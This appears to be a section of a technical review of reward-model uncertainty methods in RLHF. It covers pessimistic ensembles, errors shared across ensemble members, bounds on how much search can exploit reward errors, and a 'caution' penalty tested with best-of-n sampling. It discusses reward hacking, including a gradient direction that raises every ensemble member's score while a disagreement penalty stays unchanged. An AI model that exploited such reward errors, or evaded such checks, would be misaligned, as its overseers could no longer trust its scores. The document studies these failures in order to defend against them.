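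Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several of these rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can shift probability towards the less favourable rewards but pays β times the KL divergence for doing so. For an ensemble with rewards r₁ to r_M, the lowest value the adversary can reach is

−β log(average of exp(−rᵢ/β))

A very large β gives the mean and a very small one gives the lowest reward. If the uncertainty is Gaussian, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

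For a finite ensemble, these versions behave differently along a ray. The average of the exponentials eventually depends almost entirely on the network with the lowest slope, so the exact formula ends up rising by 0.10 per unit in the example, whatever β is. The version with the variance turns down, but only by falling below the lowest of the five predictions. Hahami and colleagues call this over-pessimistic, because no reweighting of the ensemble could produce so low a score. They still recommend the variance as a default, since small ensembles give poor estimates of anything more detailed. With five networks, even the estimate of the variance has a typical relative error of about 71 per cent.

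Other pessimistic methods have the same limits. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the lowest reward in an ensemble together with a KL penalty. The lowest reward falls along a ray only if at least one member's reward falls. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) relates its method to the worst reward over a confidence set of weights, for a reward that is linear in fixed features. If that set is an ellipsoid, the worst reward is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, so both terms grow linearly with the features.

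### Errors that every network shares

Networks trained on the same data tend to continue the same trend at the edge of that data, so they may agree closely on a wrong slope. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect such an error. Adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting it from every network's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so the same scores could come from a good answer or from a bad one that every network overrates.

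Each network's error can be written as a shared part plus an individual part. Averaging J networks divides the variance of the individual part by J but leaves the shared part unchanged. Disagreement between the networks measures only the individual part. The table gives two cases with five networks.

| Variance of shared error | Variance of individual errors | Average disagreement | Variance of the mean's error | Limit on overstatement |
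|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.02 | 3.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 |

The first ensemble has a tenth of the second's disagreement but five times its error. Larger ensembles don't fix this. If the errors of any two networks have a correlation of 0.5, five networks reduce the error as much as 1.7 independent ones would, and a hundred reduce it as much as 2 would.

The last column shows how much a search could exploit these errors. Suppose the search picks the best of K answers, and v is the variance of the mean's error. If the errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's and average zero for each prompt, Afrin and Shihab prove that the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most

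√(2v log K)

on average. The table uses K = 1,000. The proof extends to a search that reacts to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay as well behaved given everything the search has seen. A gradient search for high scores could easily violate that condition.

Such a search can also raise the mean score without increasing disagreement. If the networks' gradients are linearly independent, there is a direction in which every network's score rises at the same rate. A small step in that direction raises the mean but leaves the differences between the networks unchanged, so a penalty on disagreement doesn't increase. If five gradients are equally long and perpendicular to one another, each score rises in this direction at 1/√5, or about 45 per cent, of its steepest slope. An image classifier with 3,072 inputs has more than enough dimensions for such a direction.

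Detecting shared errors requires an outside measure of quality, such as a program that checks answers. Afrin and Shihab add that noise in this measure looks exactly like a shared error. They remove the noise by using two measures with independent errors.

According to Hahami and colleagues, pessimistic ensembles in earlier experiments reduced reward hacking in language models, but their members could share the same failures, and using the members' lowest reward sometimes worked worse than using their mean when the ensemble was small or its members were correlated.

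### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use one additional network instead of an ensemble to measure how unfamiliar an answer is. They train this network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its errors should be larger on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its squared error from the reward, a penalty they call caution.

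They tested it with best-of-n sampling. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and they checked whether the highest-scoring answer was correct. The predictor learned only from answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In the table, the first number is the highest accuracy at any number of samples, and the second is the accuracy with 512 samples.

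| Benchmark | Reward alone | Caution alone | Reward and caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

Caution clearly reduced the damage from searching more widely. The paper's statement that accuracy on GSM8K improved steadily with more samples is slightly too strong, since accuracy fell by 1.5 points from its peak.

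The results are better evidence for choosing typical answers than for using the combined score. Caution alone, which ignores the reward, came within a point of the combined score at 512 samples on GSM8K and beat it on the other two benchmarks. Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one example from the paper, the answer with the highest reward was wrong and lacked the required final line. On a different question, the answer with the highest combined score was correct and had that line.

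The strength of the penalty affected accuracy but did not need precise tuning. On GSM8K, accuracy at 512 samples rose from 71.2 per cent without the penalty to 76.0 at a weight of 0.4 and 81.0 at 0.8. Replacing the reward model's features with those of a random network reduced accuracy at a weight of 0.8 to 74.9 per cent. The largest predictors reproduced the features best but gave lower GSM8K accuracy than the small ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that the largest predictors had also become good at reproducing the features of unusual answers.

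An appendix to *From Curiosity to Caution* proves that the method beats ordinary best-of-n sampling in simplified linear and two-layer ReLU settings, which it describes as aids to intuition, not realistic models. In the experiments, the search only chose among answers that the language model had already written. A search that changed the answers to raise the penalized score could move toward text that the reward model scores too highly and for which the predictor's error is low.
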